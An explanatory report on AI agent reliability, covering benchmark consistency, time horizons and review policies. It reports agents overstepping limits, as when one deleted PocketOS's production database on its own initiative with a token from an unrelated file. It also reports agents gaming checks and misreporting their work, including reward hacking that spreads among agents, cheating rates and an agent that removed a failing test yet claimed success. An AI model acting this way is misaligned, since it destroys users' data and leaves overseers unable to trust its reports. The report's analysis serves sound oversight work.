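The December paper shows that, given three attempts at each task, GPT-6 Astra passed 75% of tasks at least once (pass@3) and 49% all three times (pass^3). Its chance of passing on a single attempt was 62.5%. Rubio-Licht described the agent's accuracy as falling from 75% to 49% when the test was repeated, but both figures come from the same three attempts, and repetition didn't make the agent worse.

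GPT-6 Astra passed all three attempts in about 49% of cases and failed all three in 25%. In the remaining 26%, the results were mixed, and about half of the attempts passed. The agent is therefore closer to one that always completes certain tasks than to one that is equally unpredictable on all of them, but its results in over a quarter of cases still depend partly on chance. Three attempts are too few to prove that an agent is dependable, because an agent with an 80% chance of completing a task will still pass all three about half the time.

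Retrying can help only with tasks that an agent sometimes completes and sometimes fails. Three attempts would raise GPT-6 Astra's success rate from 62.5% to 75.1% if someone could always pick out a good result when there was one, but the previous failures of human and AI reviewers suggest that this assumption is optimistic. Agreement between attempts is a useful hint that a result is correct, but it can mislead because an agent may well misread a request the same way every time.

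METR found a similar pattern in software. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and sometimes succeeded at the rest. The success rate for tasks of a given length therefore depends both on real differences between the tasks and on chance differences between attempts at the same task.

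### Whether consistency keeps up with accuracy

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether models become more predictable as they become more accurate. They used 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the newest. Each model tried every task five times. The tasks came from GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing and work with files, and τ-bench, a simulation of airline customer service.

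Researchers measured consistency separately from success. If an agent completes a task in a share *p* of its attempts, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². This equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds in four of five attempts scores only 0.36.

Accuracy rose substantially over the two years, but consistency improved little. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. They usually chose similar kinds of actions on each attempt but carried them out in a different order. An overall score that also covered tolerance of changed conditions and the ability to predict failures rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

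This is less discouraging than it may sound, because an agent that always fails counts as perfectly consistent. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly in part because they failed the same tasks every time. An agent that succeeds four times in five is more useful than one that never succeeds, even though it is less consistent. Pass^k depends on both accuracy and consistency, so it can rise even if consistency doesn't. On ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra's results varied between attempts in 26% of cases, compared with 33% for all agents combined. That difference is modest given that its pass rate was almost 20 points above the average, which broadly supports what Rabanser and colleagues found with older models.

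Unpredictable agents would be easier to use if they could warn people about their likely failures. Newer models are better calibrated, so when they report 80% confidence, they are right closer to 80% of the time. But calibration alone doesn't tell a user which results to check, because an agent that succeeds at 70% of its tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated. Agents' ability to tell their good results from bad ones improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the latest models.

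The wording of a request can also change the result. Rabanser and colleagues rewrote each task in five ways without changing its meaning, as if one customer wrote "cancel my subscription" and another wrote "end my plan". Many models were sensitive to these changes, though most handled technical faults well, such as a tool timing out.

*Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared how much results change when a test is repeated and when its prompt is slightly altered. It tested two Llama models and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with deliberate randomness switched off, on 150 very short tasks in which a model only had to call the right tools with the right details. Over ten identical runs, the result changed at least once on only 0.7% to 2.7% of the tasks. Trivial changes to the prompt, such as removing extra spaces or adding a reminder to use the tools, barely moved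 the average score but changed which tasks passed. By a measure of how much results shifted from task to task, these changes had 11 to 58 times the effect of running the same test again.

Identical runs varied much more in the longer tasks that Rabanser and colleagues used. A likely reason is that a slight difference in an early step can change what the agent does next, while a single tool call has no later steps to change. Whatever the reason, seeing an agent complete a task once is weaker evidence than it seems that it will do so again, particularly if a colleague phrases the next request differently.

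### Professional work

Agents did much worse in 2026 on tests of paid professional work. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) describes Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark from UC Berkeley. More than 250 professionals in 55 industries supplied 1,490 of their own assignments, such as a legal filing, a financial model or the design of a manufactured part. Each would normally take a person hours to weeks. Agents got no partial credit, so they could fail a task over one missing file.

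The best agent, GPT-5.5 in Codex, completed 26.2% of the assignments. It completed 8.6% of the hardest ones, which involve many steps over a long stretch of work, and Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code completed none of those. Spending more on computing didn't reliably raise the success rate. In one version of the test, an agent used $630 of computing and succeeded 2.9% of the time.

The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, tests agents on projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, including architecture, video editing, game development and data analysis. Evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a client would pay for it. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*, reports that the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects in late 2025 and 4.17% by June 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6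 led. Udari Madhushani Sehwag, a researcher on the project, said that agents could complete parts of the work but not reliably all of it. A window design, for example, might look attractive but have the wrong dimensions. Logos were an exception, and evaluators sometimes preferred the agents' work to people's.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Requirement | Best result | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShellBench, December 2026 | Everyday errands and paperwork | Every criterion met | 62.5% | GPT-6 Astra |
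| Agents' Last Exam, July 2026 | Professionals' own assignments | Complete, correct product | 26.2% | GPT-5.5 |
| Remote Labor Index, June 2026 | Paid freelance projects | A client would pay for it | 4.17% | Claude Opus 4.6 |

The scores in this table differ for several reasons. Only ShellBench includes the newest models, and Claude Opus 4.6 is now well behind the leaders. The tasks also differ in length and kind. Many freelance projects need precise drawings, video or three-dimensional models, which are difficult for agents built around text and code. A low score on these projects is weak evidence about how well an agent would handle customer records. It is better evidence against the idea that agents could soon take over most freelance jobs from start to finish, although it will need updating as newer models are tested.

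None of these figures measures how much of the work agents could do. An agent that prepares nine-tenths of a legal filing would fail both professional benchmarks, but it could save a lawyer several hours if the missing part is easy to find. Sehwag also sees value in agents that speed up work a person will review.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

Most of these benchmarks report one success rate for a mixture of tasks, while METR's time horizons relate success to task length. METR reports an 80% horizon as well as the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length, measured by how long humans take, at which METR estimates an agent has an 80% chance of success.

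The 80% horizon is much shorter. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's results for GPT-5 from August 2025: 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The reason is that an agent's chance of success falls gradually as tasks get longer. If an agent completed every task up to two hours and none beyond that, the two horizons would be the same. The curve has the form

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

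where *t* is the human time, *h* the 50% horizon and *β* the steepness of the decline. GPT-5's two horizons imply a *β* of about 0.8. On this curve, its chance would be 31% on a six-hour task, and it would reach 95% only on tasks shorter than about four minutes.

Extending the curve to 99% would give a horizon of roughly half a minute, but that estimate would be unreliable. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and the result would depend heavily on broken tasks and choices of method.

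*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives another reason for caution about short tasks. In data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models, tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as those that take 30. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Improving a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than improving it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This pattern also suggests that GPT-5's 80% horizon was rather uncertain, because a small change in the model's success rate on short tasks could have moved the horizon a long way.

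METR has had trouble finding tasks hard enough to test the latest models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has few very long tasks, and it has to estimate how long many of them take people because nobody has been timed doing them. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit. The model still sometimes misread subtle instructions and, in an open-ended research task, chose poor measures of success.

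The choice of method also matters more now. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model in March, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the differences between the people METR timed would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting the attempts in which people failed would raise them by 28% to 47%. But the rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's data are thus a much better guide to how fast agents improve than to whether a particular agent will finish a particular job.

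METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one new task, models had to design evaluations for METR, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An agent with a time horizon of many hours in software could therefore have a much shorter one in other work.

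### How test scores differ from real use

Some features of benchmarks make agents look more capable than they would be in ordinary use. The most important is probably clear instructions, like those in METR's tasks. The agents that Li and colleagues tested met far fewer requirements when requests sounded like those of ordinary users. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their scores drop substantially when graders judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

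The human completion times used to calculate time horizons also make agents look more capable. The experts METR hires know little about the project beforehand, so they take longer than someone who works on it every day. METR compares them to new employees or freelancers. A task that takes such a person two hours might take the regular developer 40 minutes, so an agent that completes it has done only 40 minutes of that developer's work.

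Other features make agents look worse, and the lack of human help may matter most. In the dinner task, someone could have asked the agents to name the booking, calendar, receipts, chat and voucher files too. If the agents had then added the names without changing anything else, the success rate would have risen from 26% to 87%. Answers to agents' questions made a similar difference in Pu and colleagues' tool-use tasks, and people stepped in during many of the successful tasks at OpenAI.

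Help from a user doesn't fix everything. A user can ask for a missing file name in a short message that takes a few seconds to write. But someone has to find a duplicate freight payment before asking the agent to remove it, which means doing much of the checking again.

Faulty grading can make scores too low or too high. Of the 50 airline tasks originally in τ-bench, 24 had errors such as wrong answers in the key or ambiguous instructions. When Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26, accuracy rose significantly for all the models. Calibration also improved, because agents that were confident and right on the faulty tasks had looked overconfident. A grader can also accept bad work, as some of BenchMeUp's checks did.

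These biases don't cancel out predictably. An agent that scores 60% on ShellBench might do better for an experienced user who picks the best settings and adds a missing detail, and worse for someone who writes a vague request and never looks at the result. The measure that counts completions with at most *k* interventions could show how much of this difference comes from a few short replies, but ShellBench's results include only attempts that agents made entirely alone.

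## What goes wrong when supervision is thin

An agent that fails a benchmark task usually does no harm, but in real use it can destroy something that worked before it started. Several people published accounts of such accidents in 2026. Most give only one side, usually that of whoever lost the data.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday, April 24, 2026, it had an agent working in its staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. The agent ran Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor, a coding harness. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*:

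1. The agent found a login credential that didn't match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage that PocketOS rented from the hosting company Railway.
2. To do this, it needed a token, a long password that lets software act on an account. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed deletions.
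3. The agent sent Railway a single request to delete the volume, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation.
4. The volume held the production database, the live one that customers relied on. Its backups disappeared with it.

The deletion took nine seconds. Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes but more than 30 hours later still had no answer about recovery. In the meantime, PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, the rental businesses had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. On April 27, according to Tom's Hardware, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data.

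Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's version, which differs from Crane's on the token and the backups. Crane wrote that every Railway token has full power over the account. Abdelwahab replied that customers can limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but admitted that Railway hadn't made the choice obvious. Both may be partly right, because the narrower tokens limit where software can act, but apparently not what it can do there. A token that could change domains in production might therefore have been able to delete the production database too.

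Crane wrote that Railway stored the backups in the same volume as the data. Abdelwahab says that Railway also keeps disaster copies at another site, and that the deletion only made PocketOS's own backups look unavailable. Some copy clearly survived, since Railway recovered everything, but PocketOS couldn't reach it on Saturday, when its customers needed the data.

A person could have stopped the agent only before it sent the request. Crane doesn't mention whether Cursor asked anyone to approve the command. If it did, the prompt would have identified the volume by a code beginning "3d2c42fb", with nothing to show that it held live data. Stepping in would have been easier earlier, when the agent hit the mismatch or began using a token from an unrelated file, and a well-behaved agent would have asked a question at that point.

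When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane treats this "confession" as evidence of what went wrong. The explanation fits the agent's actions, but agents sometimes give wrong reasons for what they did. The rule the agent quoted as one it had broken is also narrower than Crane suggests. It prohibits destructive commands in Git, a program that records the history of a project's files, and the agent had used a web request. The agent should still have understood the point of the rule, but nobody can list every dangerous command in advance.

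Railway's system was dangerous even without an agent. Someone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion requested by software took effect at once. Eleven days before the PocketOS accident, a customer who had deleted the wrong volume and lost production data asked for help on Railway's support forum, in a thread called *Postgress volume lost*. A Railway employee replied that software requests delete volumes immediately and permanently. Railway extended the 48-hour delay to software requests, and to backups, only after the PocketOS accident.

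### Live data mistaken for a test copy

In July, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Opus 5 had wiped a website's database in about ten minutes. Antipov (2026) retells the post in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), so the only source for the details is the developer's account.

The developer was reworking the site's comparison pages. The agent had a direct connection to the live database and permission to run commands and fix problems in the database's structure. It used Prisma, a tool that manages this structure. For some operations, Prisma needs a "shadow" database, a disposable one that it empties and rebuilds by replaying past changes. The agent gave Prisma the live database's address as the shadow, so Prisma emptied the live database and began to rebuild it from an outdated list of changes.

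All 22 tables lost their contents, including users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two vanished entirely because the outdated list had never included them. The agent then stopped, checked the damage and told the developer it was to blame. The site was a personal project. The developer recovered much of the data from backups and other sources but had to rebuild parts of the site.

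An approval prompt might not have helped here either. The command was "prisma migrate diff", and programmers normally use "diff" to mean a harmless comparison of two versions. The danger came from a setting later in the command. To catch it, the developer would have had to know what Prisma does to a shadow database and recognize the live database's address.

In September, another developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* treats this as an allegation, and the Reddit post it relies on has since disappeared. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent was repairing software that analyzes historical stock-options data, and most of the work went well. One job was to rebuild a test environment that contained Windows junctions, which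 look like folders but point to files stored elsewhere. The agent treated them as ordinary folders, so it deleted the live files they pointed to.

It also damaged the project's Git repository, which held the history of the files. Developers often use Git to undo mistakes, but a repository is usually on the same disk as the project unless someone copies it to another computer. Reddit commenters criticized the developer for having no remote backup.

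The agent deleted about 468 files a second. If the developer had stopped it after ten seconds, nearly 4,700 files would already have been gone.

### A deletion that probably involved no agent

In October, the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished second season of a reality show, *The Challenge Sverige*, weeks before its premiere on November 22. Its unnamed sources claimed that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server. Gil (2026) relayed the story in English in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*.

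The broadcaster, TV4, denied that AI was responsible. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4's program director, Mia Lindqvist, blamed a failed backup, and that the broadcaster's own investigation found a person had deleted the show by mistake. A named executive and an investigation are better evidence than anonymous sources, although TV4 has its own reputation to protect. This case should therefore count as a disputed and probably false report.

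The raw footage survived, but someone has to edit the whole season again, and the premiere has moved to 2027. If TV4 is right, one person's mistake and a broken backup did as much harm as the accidents people blame on agents.

### What the accidents have in common

| | PocketOS, April | Website, July (alleged) | Stock-options software, September (alleged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Routine work in staging | Rework some pages | Repair software and rebuild its test environment |
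| Access | A token for the whole account | The live database | Live files, through links |
| False assumption | The deletion would affect only staging | The live database was disposable | The links were ordinary folders |
| Time | 9 seconds | About 10 minutes | 103 seconds |
| Recovery | All data, within three days | Much of the data | File history lost |

In all three cases, the agent treated live data as if it were safe to delete. Abdelwahab argues that a person knows the difference between production and staging even when the software treats them alike. But the customer who deleted the wrong volume in April had confused two volumes, and no agent was involved. Still, people usually remember which system their business depends on, while an agent has to work this out from names, addresses and files. At PocketOS, the volume's code didn't show that the business depended on it.

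The agents also had far more access than their tasks needed. Work in staging doesn't require permission to delete a production database, and most of the work on comparison pages could probably have used a copy of the data. Even a small task can lead to a large loss. In November, *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, in Tom's Hardware, reported that an agent running Claude had also deleted a year of lecture notes.

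Each loss was hard to reverse because the backups were missing or within the agent's reach. At PocketOS, the request that deleted the database also made its backups unavailable. The September deletion included the Git repository as well as the files. The developer in July lost less because some copies existed elsewhere. Irreversible actions made up only 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's API sample, but a single call can delete a company's database.

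To separate the agent's error from the faulty set-up around it, it helps to write the chance of a permanent loss in one session as a product:

*e* × *a* × *s* × *b*

Here *e* is the chance that the agent tries to delete the wrong thing, *a* the chance that its access allows the deletion, *s* the chance that nobody stops it in time, and *b* the chance that no usable copy survives. Each chance assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose *e* is 1 in 1,000, *a* is 50%, *s* is 90% and *b* is 20%. The chance of a permanent loss is then 9 in 100,000, or about one in 11,000 sessions. A model that made half as many of these errors would halve the risk. With the same agent, a separate backup that reduced *b* from 20% to 1% would cut the original risk to a twentieth.

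The company that trains the model mostly controls *e*, while the other three depend more on the harness, the hosting company and the user. They also tend to be high together. Someone who connects an agent directly to a live database to save time may well have put off arranging a remote backup for the same reason.

Some of the agents' errors were more serious than others. The September accident resembles an ordinary programming bug, since people also write scripts that follow a link into the wrong folder. The PocketOS agent decided to delete a volume without being asked to and without checking what it contained, and it used a token from an unrelated file to do so. An employee who did this would have to explain it even if the company's backups were perfect. Railway is therefore not entirely to blame for PocketOS's loss, though its design made the loss much worse.

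Crane and Abdelwahab also had reasons to assign blame in particular ways. Crane mostly blames Cursor and Railway, and says little about PocketOS's decision to keep the token where an agent could read it. Abdelwahab puts more of the blame on the token and the agent, and recommends Railway's own tools for connecting agents. Abdelwahab claims that agents tend to keep going after a mistake, while people stop and ask for help, but the agent in July stopped and reported the damage without being asked.

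### Losses that build up slowly

People usually notice a deleted database within minutes. An agent that runs for weeks can also lose money through many small decisions, none of which looks alarming on its own.

The best-known example is Project Vend, in which Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in the spring of 2025. The agent chose products, set prices, contacted suppliers and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work. Over about a month, the shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to under $800. The agent sold metal cubes at a loss, let customers talk it into discounts, and for a time told people to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

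In December 2025, Anthropic described a second phase that used newer models and better tools, such as a system for tracking customers and orders. The shop then rarely had a losing week. One of the most useful changes was a procedure that made the agent check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. A second agent, appointed as chief executive to impose discipline, helped much less because it approved most of the generous offers it was supposed to control. Both phases used models that are now old, so the losses are weak evidence of how a current agent would do.

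The cost of a slow failure depends on how often somebody checks. Suppose an agent's error costs *L* a day and a person checks every *T* days and would notice it. If the error is equally likely to start at any time between checks, it costs *LT*/2 on average before anyone sees it. An agent at the bicycle shop that sold five repair kits a day, each for $4 less than it cost, would lose $20 a day. The owner would lose about $300 on average with a check every 30 days, and about $70 with a weekly check. Neither schedule would have stopped a deletion that took nine seconds.

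When several agents work together for a long time, a fault can also spread among them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions, and Vaid counted how many cheated to pass an automatic check.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
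|---|---|
| Had seen a teammate's cheat accepted | 94% |
| Had seen an AI reviewer reject a teammate's cheat | 34% |
| New task and empty record, after seeing an accepted cheat earlier | 70% |
| New task and empty record, after seeing only an empty record earlier | 32% |
| In a network of 256 agents, with a cheating neighbor | 44% |
| In the same networks, without a cheating neighbor | 2% |

The comparisons within each experiment are more useful than the percentages. Agents without a bad example cheated 2% of the time in one setting and about a third of the time in others, so the baseline depends on the task and the instructions. In the experiment where 33% cheated in the first round, Vaid had told the agents that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, which some of them may have taken as permission to cheat.

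Even so, the results suggest a problem for anyone who checks on a team of agents only occasionally. Rejecting bad work doesn't undo its effect if other agents can still read it. Someone would have to remove it from the shared record, and even that might not be enough, because agents that had seen an accepted cheat were still more than twice as likely to cheat on a new task with an empty record. Restarting those agents with an empty conversation, as Papailiopoulos did for a different reason, would presumably help, but would also erase whatever else they had learned.

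### How often agents cheat

Companies choosing a model can now compare how often different agents cheat. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in early December 2026. One of its 17 benchmarks covers 20 models and gives the share of runs in which each agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains the method and gives the results for several models. The table shows some of the figures.

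| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan defines cheating broadly, to include tampering with whatever scores the work, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, the agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Most people would call that reckless rather than dishonest, and it closely resembles the accidents of 2026. A high score in this test may therefore indicate a risk of damage as well as of false claims of success.

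The differences between the best models are uncertain. For Claude Opus 5.5, the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between these models and the two worst is far too large to be due to chance. Newer models also seem to cheat less, at least in the Claude Opus line, where the rate fell from 14.1% to 4.1%.

As with success rates, an average over 25 scenarios can hide large differences between them. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, so it might cheat every time for a few users and never for the rest.

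It is also hard to know how well the figures apply to everyday use. Gray Swan describes the tasks as ordinary, but it keeps them private so that developers can't train models on them, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge how realistic they are. The company pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

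In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions from a public dataset and from the research organization Transluce's own work. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. In one session, an agent that had to convert a set of tests to a new format removed a failing test, then told the user that it had converted the tests. Agents also sometimes get around safeguards.

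At a rate of 2%, a programmer with 20 sessions a week would receive a seriously misleading report about once every two and a half weeks. Many of these would do little damage, but the programmer wouldn't know which reports to distrust. The rate could be quite different for other users, since the sample covers only programming and part of it comes from one organization.

### Why incident collections give no rate

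Zhang could calculate a rate because the number of sessions was known. Collections of accidents don't include that number, so they are easy to misread.

Reward Hacking in the Wild is one of the largest collections of AI incidents. In *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, it lists 3,607 incidents that people reported on sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. A language model sorted them into categories and rated the harm as negligible in about 41% of cases, minor in 38%, significant in 17% and severe in 3.4% (121 incidents). According to the collection, nobody has verified the reports.

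The 3.4% figure is a share of the reports people posted, so it doesn't measure how likely an agent is to cause severe harm. The reported rate of severe incidents would be about one in 830,000 sessions if the 121 incidents came from 100 million sessions, and one in 83 million if they came from 10 billion. The true number of incidents is uncertain too. If only one victim in 50 posted about a severe accident, the true rate would be 50 times the reported one.

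For the same reason, a rise in reports doesn't show that agents are getting more dangerous. The number of Claude Code users doubled in early 2026. If reports about it had also doubled, the risk to each user could have stayed the same.

Some accidents are also more likely to be reported than others. A developer who loses 48,000 files is likely to notice and tell people, while someone whose agent used the wrong exchange rate may never find out. Individuals can post on Reddit the same evening, but a large company has good reasons to keep an accident private. The July and September cases both came from individual developers, but this doesn't mean that such accidents are rare in large companies.

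Collections can also preserve early mistakes. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry, describes "significant data loss" and a 30-hour outage. It is dated April 27, the day Crane announced that the data was back. The 30-hour figure may come from Crane's complaint about how long Railway had gone without giving an answer on recovery. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* covers the same accident, so adding the two collections together would count it twice.

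The Swedish case shows how quickly a false story can spread. Prada (2026), in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season*, reported TV4's explanation about four hours after Gil's article appeared. Someone would have to correct any collection that had already recorded the first version.

Some collections of cases come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* advertises 188 "alarming cases" in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells security software, including a product called Agent Guardian. The cases may well be genuine, but Cyera benefits when customers believe that accidents are common, whereas companies that make agents have the opposite interest.

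These collections are still useful for learning how accidents happen. Researchers can learn from one well-documented case that a harmless-looking command empties a database, even if such accidents are rare. To estimate how often accidents happen, they need a sample that includes sessions in which nothing went wrong.

Even a large sample may be too small to detect rare accidents. Suppose a study of 8,600 sessions found no deleted databases. The true rate could still be as high as about one in 2,900 sessions, at 95% confidence. If a company's users ran a million similar sessions a month, up to about 350 databases could be deleted each month. Only the companies that hold the logs have enough sessions to rule this out, and they would also need to ask users what was lost.

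## Deciding how much supervision a task needs

A company can decide which of its agents' actions to check without knowing exactly how often agents delete databases. But it has to be selective, because reading harmless changes leaves less time for risky ones. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that more agents produce more changes to review without giving anyone more time to review them.

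### What makes a check worthwhile

On average, a check is worth a person's time when

*e* × *d* × *L* > *r*

where *e* is the chance that the agent's work contains an error, *d* the chance that the reviewer catches and fixes it, *L* the loss this avoids and *r* the time the check takes. The bicycle shop's owner could compare a few checks this way:

| Work to check (invented figures) | *e* | *d* | *L* | Average saving | Time to check |
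|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A repair reminder | 5% | 80% | 10 minutes | 0.4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Deletion of the old records, no backup | 1% | 80% | 40 hours | 19 minutes | 5 minutes |
| The same deletion, with a tested backup | 1% | 80% | 1 hour | 0.5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| The same deletion, no backup, tired reviewer | 1% | 15% | 40 hours | 3.6 minutes | 5 minutes |

Only the deletion without a backup is worth checking, and only if the reviewer is alert, even though the agent is five times as likely to get a reminder wrong as a deletion. A tired reviewer's glance, as in the last row, is poor protection, but the owner would do better to make a backup first than to let the deletion go ahead unchecked.

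Averages can also understate how much a rare disaster matters. The formula treats a 1% chance of losing 40 hours the same as a certain loss of 24 minutes, but a shop might not survive losing its records. The owner could reasonably insist on a backup before any deletion, whatever the average loss.

The chance of error differs from task to task, so a reviewer can catch more errors in the same time if something flags the likely ones. An agent's own confidence can serve as a flag, though it is often far too high. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. Even an overconfident agent can be useful here. For example, if it reports 95% confidence for most of its good work and 85% for most of its bad work, a person can review everything below 90%. The data can also provide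 flags, as in the shop's migration, where a shared phone number picks out 60 pairs of records from 3,000.

The work most likely to be wrong is not always the most useful to review first. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) score each item by multiplying its chance of error by how easily a reviewer could fix the error and how much it matters, then dividing by the cost of the review. They tested this score on 720 answers about company finances and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong, with enough capacity to review 144. Ranking by risk alone selected about 142 wrong answers, and ranking by their score selected 144. But the available evidence was enough to correct about 102 of the wrong answers selected by their score, compared with 43 of those selected by risk alone.

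No people reviewed anything in this test; fixed rules determined which errors could be corrected. The new ranking favored simple wrong numbers. In the run that Park and colleagues broke down by type of error, it left out every answer that overstated the scope of a finding, although they had rated those errors twice as serious. Weighted by severity, the remaining errors were worse than with the simpler ranking. A company that adopts such a score has to decide whether to fix the most errors or prevent the most harm.

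### Reviewing some tasks or all of them

Suppose agents complete 1,000 tasks and get 200 wrong. Software flags 300 tasks, which include 160 of the errors, and each review takes 10 minutes.

| Tasks reviewed (invented figures) | Errors that reviewers fix, of those they see | Errors left | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 flagged | 90% | 56 | 50 hours |
| 300 chosen at random | 90% | 146 | 50 hours |
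| All 1,000 | 90% | 20 | 167 hours |
| All 1,000, with fatigue | 60% | 80 | 167 hours |

Of the 56 errors in the first row, 40 weren't flagged by the software and 16 were seen by reviewers but not fixed. Reviewing everything leaves fewer errors than this only if reviewers fix more than 72% of the errors they see. After 167 hours of reviewing, they could easily fix less than that. People also seem to miss more errors when errors are rare, and only one in five of all tasks contains an error, compared with more than half of the flagged tasks.

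Even if reviewers stay alert, full review takes a lot of time. Reviewers fix 144 errors in the first 50 hours, about one every 21 minutes. In the other 117 hours, they fix 36 more, at over three hours per error. That might be a good use of time for tax returns but hardly for product descriptions. Reviewers can also introduce errors into correct work. If they did so in 2% of the correct tasks they saw, full review would add 16 errors and selective review about three.

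The company wouldn't know about the 40 unflagged errors unless someone looked for them. Checking a random 70 of the 700 unflagged tasks would take about 12 hours and find about four of the errors. Repeating the check occasionally, for example after a change of model, would show whether the flags still worked.

### How READY sets a level of review

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, turn this choice into a procedure for companies that give an agent the same kind of work many times. READY stands for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment. In its simplest form, it works like this:

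1. The company defines success for one kind of work and sets a reliability target, the share of cases that the agent and its reviewers together must get right.
2. The agent completes a set of representative cases alone. The company records whether each result was right and how confident the agent said it was.
3. On half of the cases, the company compares review policies, such as "accept results with at least 90% confidence and send the rest to a person". The agent has already finished, so the company can try every cutoff on the same results. It picks the cheapest policy that meets the target with a margin to spare.
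4. The company fixes that policy and tests it on the other half. The policy qualifies only if the lower end of the confidence interval for its reliability reaches the target.

The reliability of a policy is

*R* = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*

where *c* is the share of cases accepted without review, *a* the share of those that are right, and *h* the share of reviewed cases that end up right. The average cost of a case is the agent's running cost plus, for the share that goes to a person, the cost of a review.

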